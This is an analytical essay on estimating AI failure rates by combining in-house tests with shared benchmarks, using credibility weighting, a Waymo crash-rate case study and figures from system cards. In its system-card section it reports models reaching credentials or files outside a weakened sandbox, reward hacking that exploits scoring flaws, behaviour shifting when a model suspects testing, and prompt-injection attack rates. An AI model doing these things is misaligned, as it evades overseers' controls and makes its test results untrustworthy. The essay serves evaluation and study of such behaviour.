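Selective reporting can make a whole group of systems look safer even if every published score is correct. Desai and colleagues note that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may get it wrong because of a stereotype or poor reasoning. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

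BBQ's correlation with ability also depends on which questions are used. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 for questions whose answers are in the text and −0.37 for questions whose answers are not. BBQ's creators intended the answerable questions as a comparison for the others, but Ren and colleagues say that developers, including Google DeepMind, have reported them as a safety result.

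A developer doesn't have to hide anything to create this bias. Suppose a system's failure rates on different benchmarks follow a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If every developer runs five benchmarks and publishes only the lowest rate, the published rates will be about 3.5 points too low on average.

### Reference systems and sequestered tests

MLCommons tries to make AILuminate scores easier to interpret by grading each system against a reference built from openly available models. A system is "Very Good" if its violation rate is below half the reference's, "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times the reference's, "Fair" if it is up to three times, and "Poor" if it is higher. "Excellent" requires a violation rate below 0.1%, regardless of the reference's rate.

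Comparing rates in this way corrects for some judge errors but not others. Suppose a system truly fails 3% of the time and the reference fails 8%, so the ratio is 0.375 and the system should be graded "Very Good". If the judge misses one unsafe response in five, the measured rates are 2.4% and 6.4%, and the ratio is still 0.375. But if the judge catches every unsafe response and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, the measured rates are 7.9% and 12.6%. The ratio is then 0.62, and the grade drops to "Good". MLCommons designed its judge to err mainly by flagging safe responses. The difference between the two rates is less sensitive to these false alarms, falling only from 5 percentage points to about 4.8 in this example.

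A grade also doesn't measure how often either system would fail in a developer's own setting. The developer could learn more by running the reference models on its in-house tests for comparison, if the relationship between the systems stays the same across settings.

The NIST programme announced in July 2026 deals with contamination by withholding its test data from the developers whose models it tests. Developers can't train on tests they haven't seen, and because NIST runs the models itself, they can't rerun a test until they get a good result. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts resemble actual use or whether the judge labels the responses correctly. If NIST has to reach a model through its developer's servers, each round of testing also exposes the prompts to that developer.

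The programme also accepts outside datasets, so a group of hospitals could contribute questions like those their patients ask. The developer of a medical chatbot would then have much less need to assume that a general benchmark applies to it.

### The weight when the benchmark is biased

Bühlmann's weight assumes that the group average is correct for the developer's own kind of test. Suppose that comparable systems have an average failure rate of m there, but the benchmark average is m + b. The bias b includes the effects of the judge, contamination, selective reporting and any difference in setting. If the developer's observed rate is p and its true rate is θ, the error of the weighted estimate is

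Z(p − θ) + (1 − Z)(m + b − θ)

Write S for the within-system variance, T for the between-system variance and n for the number of in-house tests. The average squared error is then

Z²S/n + (1 − Z)²(T + b²)

The bias has the same effect as extra variation between systems. The weight that minimises the error is

Z = (T + b²)/(T + b² + S/n)

In the running example, T is 0.0016 and S is 0.104. If b is 5 percentage points, b² is 0.0025, so Z rises from 0.48 to about 0.70 and the estimate falls from 8.6% to 7.1%. The benchmark average then carries as much weight as about 25 tests of the developer's own system, down from 65.

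| Benchmark bias | Best Z | Estimated failure rate | Typical error with the best Z | Typical error if Z stays at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.48 | 8.6% | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 3 points | 0.59 | 7.9% | 3.2 points | 3.3 points |
| 5 points | 0.70 | 7.1% | 3.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 points | 0.87 | 5.9% | 3.9 points | 5.9 points |

The 60 in-house tests alone have a typical error of 4.2 points, so a developer that keeps the original weight does worse than one that ignores the benchmark if the bias exceeds about 5.8 points. Errors of that size are plausible because separate errors combine. If the judge typically adds an error of 4 points and the difference in setting adds an independent error of 3, the combined error is typically √(4² + 3²), or 5 points.

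The formula applies when the developer can guess the size of a bias but doesn't know its direction. A developer that knows the direction should correct the average instead of only reducing its weight. With Z at 0.48, correcting a benchmark that is 5 points too high gives an estimate of 6.0%, and correcting one that is 5 points too low gives 11.2%. A developer with a release threshold of 10% would make opposite decisions in these two cases, but the 7.1% estimate doesn't account for the direction of the bias.

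Allowing for bias makes this system look safer, as does any increase in the assumed spread. If b is 5 points, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds 10% falls from 27% to about 14%. This reduction is reasonable only if the in-house tests have no bias of their own, such as bias from the system recognising that it is being tested.

The benchmark measures only the sum m + b, so b can't be determined from benchmark results alone. An average of 12% could mean that comparable systems fail 7% of the time in the developer's setting and the benchmark is 5 points too high, or that they fail 17% of the time and it is 5 points too low. For a single system, increasing the number of prompts from 12,000 to 12 million would reduce the standard error from 0.3 points to 0.01, but both explanations would be as plausible as before. Testing more systems doesn't help either, since a judge that is too strict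 with all of them raises the whole average.

The developer's own result is not much help in detecting bias. Its observed rate of 5% is 7 points below the benchmark average, but luck and real differences between systems would typically produce a gap of 5.8 points even without bias.

To estimate b, the developer needs results for other systems in its own setting. It could run five comparable systems on its 60 tests, for a total of 300 runs, and compare their failure rates with their benchmark scores. The average difference would have a standard error of at least 1.9 points. The real uncertainty would be larger because all five systems would be run on the same 60 tests, and an unusually hard selection would raise all their failure rates. An easier check is to have people relabel a random sample of the benchmark's responses, but this measures only the part of the bias that comes from the judge.

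## Robotaxi crash rates as a field test of credibility weighting

Robotaxis are AI systems with public records of both crashes and miles driven, so researchers can use them to test credibility weighting on real-world harm. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) does this for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The preprint covers 648 crashes in four US cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The crash reports come from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Jang kept only those that confirmed the automated driver was in control, and estimated that the cars drove about 116 million miles in that period with nobody at the wheel.

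| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Credibility weight (Z) | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights come from the Bühlmann-Straub formula, with miles in place of tests. The group average is 5.59 crashes per million miles. Austin's own rate is nearly twice that, but it gets so little weight that Austin's estimate is almost the same as San Francisco's and Los Angeles's.

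### Why hundreds of crashes earn moderate weights

The weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, which is the mileage a city would need before its own record counted for half of its estimate. None of the four cities had reached it. If each city's crashes arrived independently at a constant rate, the standard formulas would give a K of only about 0.7 million miles, and every weight would be above 0.9.

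The difference comes from how Jang measured the variance within cities. Jang split each city's record by software version and quarter and measured how much the crash rate varied between the pieces, rather than assuming a constant rate. Bühlmann-Straub treats all of that variation as noise, including real changes caused by new software, so a city with an unstable crash rate gets a moderate weight even if it has had hundreds of crashes.

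Some of the variation may be artificial. About 99% of the crash reports list the same software version, and the preprint doesn't state how many miles each version drove. If an analyst assigned each of the three versions a third of the miles, the common version would seem to crash about three times as often as it really does, and the other two would seem to crash almost never. Even if all three were equally safe, that split alone would produce weights of roughly 0.1 to 0.4, close to the published ones.

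The preprint also derives an approximate weight from its hierarchical model, Z = Nτ²/(Nτ² + 1), where N is the number of crashes and τ is the standard deviation between cities on the log scale. With the model's estimate of 0.38 for τ, the weights range from 0.91 for Austin to 0.97 for San Francisco. This formula leaves out variation between quarters and software versions. The published weights of 0.12 to 0.46 therefore depend much more on which variation is treated as noise than on the number of crashes.

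### Estimated miles and minor crashes

Crash reports don't include the miles driven, so Jang estimated total mileage from Waymo's published milestones and divided it among the cities according to their shares of all the miles Waymo had driven through December 2025. Those shares include earlier years, when Phoenix accounted for more of the driving and Austin for little or none.

Waymo's mileage totals for each city allow a rough check. EVMagz, a trade site, gives the totals through June 2025, and Waymo gives them through March 2026. The difference is the number of miles driven in the nine months between.

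| City | Jang's miles (millions) | Jang's rate | Miles from Waymo's totals (millions) | Recalculated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 34.2 | 3.9 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 37.2 | 6.8 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 35.4 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12.6 | 5.9 |

The recalculated rates are somewhat too high, because the crash data cover up to two months more than the mileage data. But the differences between cities are much smaller, and Austin no longer stands out. If Jang's mileage were exact, the 95% interval for Austin's 74 crashes would run from 8.0 to 12.7 per million miles, well above 5.9, so the error in the mileage was larger than the uncertainty from chance. Jang reports how the overall rate would change if the total were between 100 million and 130 million miles, but that range doesn't cover mistakes in how the total is divided.

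Weighting moved Jang's raw rates closer to the recalculated rates in three of the four cities. For Austin, the weighted estimate is 6.12, close to the recalculated 5.9. Shrinkage reduces the effect of any error that makes a city look unusual, including errors the analyst doesn't know about.

The ranking also depends on which crashes count. Waymo reports that neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour in 41% of its crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Austin has the highest crash rate in Jang's data but the lowest rate of crashes with a reported injury in Waymo's figures through June 2026, at 0.52 per million miles. Los Angeles has the highest injury-crash rate in those figures, at 0.86. The rules for reporting minor crashes also changed on 16 June 2025, the month Jang's data begin. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), some crashes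 with less than $1,000 in damage no longer have to be reported, depending partly on which vehicle struck the other.

### Borrowing more from similar cities

Bühlmann-Straub moves every city's estimate toward the same average. An insurer pricing a new service in Boston might reasonably want to give more weight to data from San Francisco than from Phoenix, and Jang proposes a way to do that. The method divides seven cities into 5,239 hexagons, each about 460 metres across, and describes each one by its roads, intersections, population, land use and past crashes. A small neural network turns each description into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to hexagons where human drivers crash about equally often. A city's position is the average of its hexagons' lists, and the similarity of two cities falls from 1 toward 0 as the distance between their positions grows.

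The hierarchical model gives each city an effect α, which is how far its log crash rate lies from what its measured features predict. In the ordinary version, the cities' effects are exchangeable. Jang's version makes the effects of similar cities correlated:

α ~ N(0, σ²S)

Here S is the table of similarities and σ is the standard deviation of the city effects. With only one comparison city, whose effect α₁ is known and whose similarity to the new city is s, the prediction for the new city's effect is

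s × α₁, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − s²)

Boston and San Francisco have a similarity of 0.87, so the formula would carry over 87% of San Francisco's effect to Boston and halve the uncertainty about Boston's effect. It would carry over nothing to a city with a similarity of 0. With several comparison cities, the formula also accounts for overlap among them. Denver has a similarity of 0.76 to Austin and 0.74 to Phoenix, but Austin and Phoenix are so similar (0.91) that adding Phoenix as a second comparison city hardly reduces the uncertainty about Denver.

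Austin and Phoenix are the most similar pair among the four cities with crash data, yet they have the highest and lowest crash rates in Jang's table. The better mileage figures narrow the gap but don't close it. One possible reason is that the network learned from human drivers' crashes. In Waymo's injury figures for five cities, human drivers crash 3.4 times as often per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's cars crash only 1.2 times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The rank correlation between the human and Waymo rates is 0.1. Five cities are too few to be conclusive, but these figures are little evidence that places equally risky for people are equally risky for the software.

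### Predicting a city the model hasn't seen

To test the methods, Jang left out one city at a time, fitted each model to the other three, and calculated the probability of the missing city's crash count under that model. Each method's score is the sum of the natural logarithms of its four probabilities, so higher (less negative) is better.

| Model | Total score |
|---|---|
| One common rate for all cities | −133.2 |
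| Partial pooling, exchangeable cities | −28.2 |
| Partial pooling, similarity from human crash rates | −29.6 |
| Partial pooling, learned similarity | −30.2 |
| Partial pooling, similarity from raw features | −30.2 |

The abstract states that partial pooling "decisively outperforms no pooling", but the table doesn't test that. A no-pooling model estimates each city only from its own data, so it can't make a prediction for a city that has been left out. The losing model in the table uses one rate for every city, which is complete pooling. The result is therefore evidence against ignoring the differences between cities. It doesn't show whether partial pooling beats using only a city's own data, which is the more important comparison for a developer with 60 tests.

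Phoenix accounts for 87 of the 133 points lost by the common-rate model. The other three cities' combined rate predicts about 345 crashes in Phoenix, but there were 134. If the mileage were taken from Waymo's totals, the prediction would be about 206, and the model's total score would improve from −133 to about −43. Partial pooling would probably still score higher, but by much less. It scores higher partly because it allows for cities that differ from the average and so predicts a wide range of counts, so its better score doesn't mean its central forecast was accurate.

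The learned similarity did no better than treating the cities as exchangeable. Its score is 2 points lower, but Jang found that the order of the four partial-pooling models changed when they were refitted with different random numbers. The similarity measure also had little information to share between cities. The models use six measured features to explain the differences between only four cities, which leaves city effects between −0.02 and 0.09. The estimated standard deviation of those effects is 0.38, with an uncertainty of 0.29. The prior estimate was already 0.40, with an uncertainty of 0.30, so the crash data added almost no information about how much cities differ once their features are taken into account.

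Jang used simulations to estimate how much data would be enough. Even when city effects followed the learned similarity, about a quarter of the simulated four-city tests showed no advantage over treating cities as exchangeable. With 40 crashes per city, the learned similarity needed about twelve cities to beat the raw-feature version 80% of the time. That figure is optimistic because the simulation assumes that the learned similarity is correct.

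Waymo's September 2026 launches brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), but its mileage table through June 2026 lists only five. Atlanta has the fewest miles of the five, with 8.6 million. At the average crash rate, a city needs about 7 million miles to record 40 crashes, so a proper test will have to wait until the newer cities have similar mileage.

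### Software versions and forecasts for new cities

In Jang's model, crash rates vary more between software versions than between cities. The standard deviation on the log scale is 1.02 between versions and 0.38 between cities. An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the crash rate by about 2.8 for versions and 1.5 for cities.

The figure for versions is weak evidence, however, because there are only three versions and two of them together account for about 1% of the reports, or six or seven crashes. In the model, the common version (fifth-generation hardware with Version 10 software) has about 14 times the crash rate per mile of Version 9 on the same hardware. It is hard to believe that an update made the cars that much worse. More likely, the analysis credited the rarer versions with miles they didn't drive.

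The version effect also distorts the forecasts for new cities. Jang's median forecasts are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, all far below the 2.90 in Phoenix, the lowest rate of any city in the data. The formula for a new city is

λ = exp(β₀ + xβ + α)

Here λ is the crash rate, β₀ is a baseline, xβ is the contribution of the city's features and α is the city effect. The formula omits the version effect, γ, that the model includes for existing cities, which amounts to assuming an average version with a γ of 0. The baseline is 0.02, and exp(0.02) is about 1, so the forecasts are all near 1. They are low almost entirely because of the average-version assumption. The version that did nearly all the driving has a γ of 1.81, which multiplies the rate by about 6.1. Including it raises the medians to roughly 4.2 for Miami, 6.0 for Denver and 7.2 for Boston,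 all within the range of the existing cities.

Waymo now has a service in Denver, but its cars there don't run the common version. *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Waymo will at first use only its Ojai minivans, which have sixth-generation technology, in Denver and San Diego. With the model's effect for that generation, the Denver forecast falls to about 0.4, one-sixteenth of the forecast for the common version. If Denver has a low crash rate, nobody will be able to tell from its record alone whether the city or the new vehicle is responsible. Cities with both generations will be more informative. Waymo opened the vans to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August, according to *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026).

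The forecasts are also very uncertain. Jang narrowed the priors because wider ones gave intervals spanning several orders of magnitude, but Miami's 95% interval still runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. A little local data would change such a wide forecast substantially. After a first million miles with no crashes, Miami's median would fall from 0.68 to 0.30, and after three crashes it would rise to 2.13. Denver's forecast is narrower, and its median would move only to 0.65 or 1.76 in the same two cases.

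### Miles and prompts

The cars in this study all belong to one operator and run closely related software, so Jang borrowed data from the same system in other settings. The nearest equivalent for a language model is using a developer's own chatbot's record in English and Spanish to predict its failure rate in Portuguese. Using the 12% benchmark average means borrowing from other companies' systems, and the study provides no evidence about that. It is also a single-author preprint that relies on estimated mileage, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong with credibility weighting than of how well the method works.

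The formulas carry over to language models, and so does the test of leaving out one setting at a time. A developer can log which version handled each conversation, so it could know how much use each version had, which the robotaxi data don't show. It would still need about a dozen settings to tell whether weighting them by similarity helps.

The greatest difference is in the unit of exposure, the quantity that a count of failures is divided by. Miles are a natural unit because they measure how much a car was used, they add up across cities and years, and an operator can't get more of them without driving. But some miles are harder than others, so Waymo adjusts its human benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

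Prompts have none of these advantages. A developer can turn 60 tests into 180 in an afternoon by adding easy questions. If the system passes all the new ones, its failure rate falls from 5% to 1.7% although the system hasn't changed. The credibility formula would make this worse by giving the larger set more weight. With a K of 65, Z would rise from 0.48 to 0.73, and the estimate would fall from 8.6% to 4.4%. The number of prompts also has no fixed relation to the amount of use, so 12,000 benchmark prompts can't be converted into a number of customer conversations, whereas miles driven in one city can be compared with miles driven in another.

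Counts from real use would be closer to miles, but the developer would still have to choose a unit. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There were 0.5 crashes per 100 miles driven, but each driver had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's rate per vehicle with a human rate per crash would make an equally safe robotaxi look twice as dangerous. The gap can be much larger with language models. If 3 of 60 ten-reply conversations contain one unsafe reply each, the failure rate is 5% per conversation and 0.5% per reply. A developer that compared its rate per reply with a benchmark's rate per conversation would understate its relative risk tenfold.

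## How developers and testing bodies report results, and a procedure for combining them

AI developers publish each major model with a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. The cards include results from in-house tests and shared benchmarks, sometimes with error bars, so they show how developers handle the two sources in practice.

### Results in system cards

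OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of result for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. In OpenAI's in-house tests, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests many developers' models, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%. OpenAI lists the two results without combining them.

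Averaging the two rates would make no sense because they use different units. The in-house failure rate of 0.21% is per query, while Gray Swan's 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would be 0.6% per attempt. Some attacks work more often than others, so the true average per attempt is probably higher. Even so, the gap between the two sources may be much smaller than the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%.

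OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but its table of misaligned outcomes in realistic work environments has neither intervals nor test counts. Astra, with its default instructions about when to ask for confirmation, had a misaligned outcome in 3.0% of these tests, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Several of Astra's rates for particular harms are 0.0%. Readers can partly work out the missing counts. Sol's rate of 0.2% for circumventing restrictions must come from at least 400 tests, because one failure in fewer tests would round to 0.3% or more. If Astra had no failures in 400 such tests, its true rate could still be as high as 0.7%.

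Anthropic pools results more formally, but for capability rather than safety. Its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses item response theory to combine many benchmark results into one index. The model scores 161.98, with a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00. Anthropic computed the interval by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method probably makes the interval too narrow. For a plain average, leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks moves the result only about half as far as drawing a completely new set would.

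The index informed Anthropic's decision about whether the model could automate AI research, but the most significant factor was the staff's experience of using the model in their daily work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also relied on judgement when it assessed the same question. It had scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks and ran three tests of its own. The model did very well on one, but METR suspected that Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. It was below expert level on the other two, which required more judgement and open-ended reasoning. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It explained why it trusted some evidence more than other evidence, but didn't assign numerical weights.

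The commentator thezvi objects to this way of deciding in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He thinks most of Anthropic's decisions are good but wants the company to say what number would have triggered a higher risk category. Some of the evidence is also thin. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished a biology task in 16 hours without the model. The Wilson interval for that share is 57% to 93%.

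Larger test sets make large differences between models clear, but can still leave small ones unresolved. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model isolated. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5 in 39%. With 1,800 independent scenarios, the intervals for the first two would be 2.4% to 4.0% and 2.6% to 4.2%, so neither is clearly safer. The improvement over Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in actual use harder to predict.

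Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a small drop in the model's election integrity results as within the margin of error. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company later advised other developers, in November 2026, to state statistical uncertainty, check model judges against human experts and document their test settings.

### Joint tests and published guidance

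In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published results from running some of their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. If enough developers took part, such exchanges would let each one estimate the group average and the between-system variance on its own tests. Two companies are too few for that, and they didn't produce a pooled estimate.

National AI institutes have also run joint exercises, in which several institutes test the same models and compare their methods. These exercises are better for learning how much a result depends on the tester than how much systems differ. A developer needs to know both, because differences between testers add to the apparent spread between systems.

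The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessors can check a developer's own evaluations, test its claims by different methods, or supply expertise it lacks. When assessors repeat a developer's tests, they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a decision threshold. The Forum acknowledges that assessors' results are hard to compare because the field has no technical standards for such evaluations. Its advice covers what to test and who should do it but doesn't address how to average the results.

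NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is more statistical. According to Princeton University's comment, it advises evaluators to separate variation between test items from output noise. The draft also recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual items along with the totals. Item-level results would help other developers estimate K. But the practices Princeton discusses don't specify how much weight to give shared results, and neither do the Forum's recommendations or the parts of the system cards described above.

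### A procedure for combining the results

The following procedure combines methods from insurance, clinical trials and model evaluation, and is not an established standard. Researchers have tested its parts separately, mostly outside AI safety.

1. State the target: the setting, the population of tests, the unit (such as a prompt or a conversation), what counts as a failure, who judges it, the release limit and the rule for applying it.
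2. Choose the comparable systems and the shared benchmark before seeing any in-house results. List known differences and decide how to correct for them.
3. Estimate the group's mean and between-system variance from the individual systems' results, after subtracting variation due to chance.
4. Run the in-house tests and count how many are independent. Calculate how likely such a result would be for a system from the group, and look for a cause if it would be very unlikely.
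5. Calculate Z, the combined estimate and its interval.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible assumptions, including one version without the shared data.
7. Report the in-house, shared and combined figures together, with Z and the range from step 6.

The first step rules out some test sets that developers already have. For example, OpenAI built its production benchmarks from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A developer couldn't compare those rates with a limit on failures in ordinary use. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) could help with this step because it offers a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own objectives.

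The order of the steps matters because a developer can often defend more than one comparison group. Suppose three possible groups have average failure rates of 8%, 12% and 16%, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. A result of 3 failures in 60 then gives combined estimates of 6.3%, 8.6% and 11.4%, respectively. A developer that chose the group after seeing its own result could put its estimate above or below a 10% limit.

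Step 3 may show that the group average deserves little weight. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes Gray Swan's tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If systems had a mean rate of 20% and a standard deviation of 20 points, K would be only 3, and 60 in-house tests would get a weight of 0.95.

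### Three failures in 60, step by step

Suppose the developer defines its target as ordinary customer conversations, writes 60 independent tests to represent them and has people judge the results. It will release the system only if there is at most a 5% chance that the true failure rate exceeds 10%. Its ten comparable systems have a mean failure rate of 12% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so K is 65, as before.

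The developer's system then fails 3 of the 60 tests. A system from the group would do at least that well about 14% of the time, so this result shows no sign of a conflict. The combined posterior is again Beta(10.8, 114.2), with a Z of 0.48 and an estimate of 8.6%. A robust mixture with an 80% initial weight on the group gives almost the same estimate, 8.5%.

The table shows the results of step 6. The upper bound in each row is one-sided, so there is a 5% chance that the true rate is higher, given that row's assumptions.

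| Assumption | Z | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, no shared data | 0.97 | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Standard deviation of 4 points between systems | 0.48 | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| Standard deviation of 1 point | 0.05 | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Standard deviation of 8 points | 0.79 | 6.4% | 11.6% |
| 4 points, with a benchmark bias of 5 points in an unknown direction | 0.70 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
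| 4 points, but the 60 prompts are 20 scenarios in three wordings, and one scenario fails | 0.24 | 10.4% | 16.2% |

Some estimates are below 10% and others are above it, but every upper bound is above 10%. The developer's rule therefore gives the same answer in every row, and the developer can decide without first settling how much systems differ.

It could then report that the system failed 3 of 60 independent tests (5%, with a 95% interval of 1.7% to 13.7%) and that ten comparable systems failed an average of 12% of the shared benchmark, with a standard deviation of 4 points. With a Z of 0.48, the combined estimate is 8.6% (4.4% to 14.1%). Under the other assumptions, it ranges from 6.4% to 11.6%. Readers who distrust the benchmark can use the 5% figure, and those who prefer a different K can calculate their own estimate.

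### How many tests the release limit requires

Borrowing raised the upper bound from 12.2% to 13.1% because the shared data moved the whole estimate upwards, which more than offset the gain in precision. With this prior, the upper bound would be 10.1% even if the system had passed all 60 tests, so a developer that starts from the group's 12% has in effect decided that 60 tests can't justify release.

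It can run more. Rearranging Bühlmann's formula gives the number of tests needed for a chosen weight:

n = KZ/(1 − Z)

If Z is 0.8 and K is 65, n is 65 × 0.8/0.2, or 260. The next table assumes that the system keeps failing exactly 5% of the tests.

| In-house tests | Failures | Z | Upper bound, in-house data only | Combined estimate | Upper bound, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 0.48 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.1% |
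| 120 | 6 | 0.65 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| 180 | 9 | 0.73 | 8.5% | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| 260 | 13 | 0.80 | 7.8% | 6.4% | 8.8% |

The in-house data alone would meet the limit by 120 tests, and the combined data by 180. A Z of 0.8 isn't a safety standard in itself.

The developer can also work out in advance whether more testing is likely to change the decision. If it adds 200 tests, for a total of 260, the combined upper bound stays below 10% as long as at most 13 of the new tests fail. A system with a true failure rate of 5% has an 87% chance of meeting that limit, and one with a true rate of 10% has a 6% chance. The extra runs would cost $2,800 at $14 each, the cost per run of the most expensive coding agents mentioned earlier.

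### When one error costs more than the other

A requirement of 95% certainty implies a judgement about costs. Suppose that releasing a system above the limit costs r times as much as delaying one below it. If P is the probability that the true rate is above the limit, releasing has a lower expected cost than delaying when

P × r < 1 − P, or P < 1/(1 + r)

The 5% rule corresponds to an r of 19. A developer that considered the two errors equally bad would release whenever P was below 50%, and one that considered a wrong release 99 times as bad as the other error would release only when P was below 1%.

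In the example, P is about 13% with the in-house data and a flat prior, and 27% with the combined data. If r is 5, the developer should release when P is below 16.7%, so it would release based on the in-house data alone but not on the combined data. The borrowed data change the decision only when r is between about 2.7 and 6.8, so the developer doesn't need to settle how much weight to give the benchmark when r is outside that range.

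This rule treats failure rates of 10.1% and 40% as equally bad. If the harm grows in proportion to the size of the error, the developer can instead choose an estimate that reflects how much worse it is to underestimate the failure rate than to overestimate it. When underestimating by one percentage point is four times as bad as overestimating by one point, the best estimate is the 80th percentile of the posterior, the value that the true rate has an 80% chance of falling below. That is 8.9% with the in-house data and a flat prior, and 10.7% with the combined data.

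### Whether good benchmark results may offset a bad in-house result

In the running example, borrowing makes the system look worse. Borrowing is more contentious when it makes a system look better, as in the earlier example with 6 failures in 60 in-house tests and a group average of 2%. Bühlmann's formula gave 3.9% and the robust mixture gave 7.6%, so a developer with a 5% limit would have a strong incentive to use Bühlmann's formula.

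There is a serious argument for allowing it. A system can look riskier than it is by chance, and a developer that borrows only when this raises its estimate will overstate the risk on average. In the group with a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 4 points, estimates made this way from 60 tests each would average about 13.2%. Delays can also do harm, particularly if the new system is safer than the one it would replace. And it seems arbitrary to drop a benchmark that the developer chose beforehand for good reasons just because the in-house result was disappointing.

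The argument against this is that the in-house tests are closer to actual use, so an alarming result may have found a problem that the benchmark can't detect. Even many more successes on the benchmark would then provide little reassurance. The developer also has a commercial interest in the answer and usually chooses the outside data. A confirmed failure also matters apart from its effect on the estimated failure rate. If the system leaked a customer's records, the developer has a fault to fix whether or not other systems leak theirs. OpenAI takes a similar view of favourable results from narrow tests. Astra never attacked the decoy targets in one set of cyber tests, but OpenAI considers that result alongside broader simulations in which failures still occurred.

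Both arguments have merit. The first is about making the estimate accurate, and for that purpose the developer should let benchmark results raise or lower it. The second is mostly about who bears the risk if the estimate is wrong, which the release rule should address. A developer can publish the combined estimate whether it is higher or lower than the in-house one, but release the system only if the upper bounds of both estimates are below the limit. Good benchmark results then could not qualify a system for release if its in-house upper bound was too high.

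Under this rule, the developer can accept no more failures than under the flat prior, however good the shared data are. The rule therefore gives up the faster approvals that make borrowing attractive in medicine, but it keeps the flat prior's low chance of approving a system that fails 10% of the time. After an alarming result, the developer's best option is usually to investigate the failures and run new tests of the same kind, as outside assessors do when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. If the 6 failures were bad luck, the new tests will probably show it.
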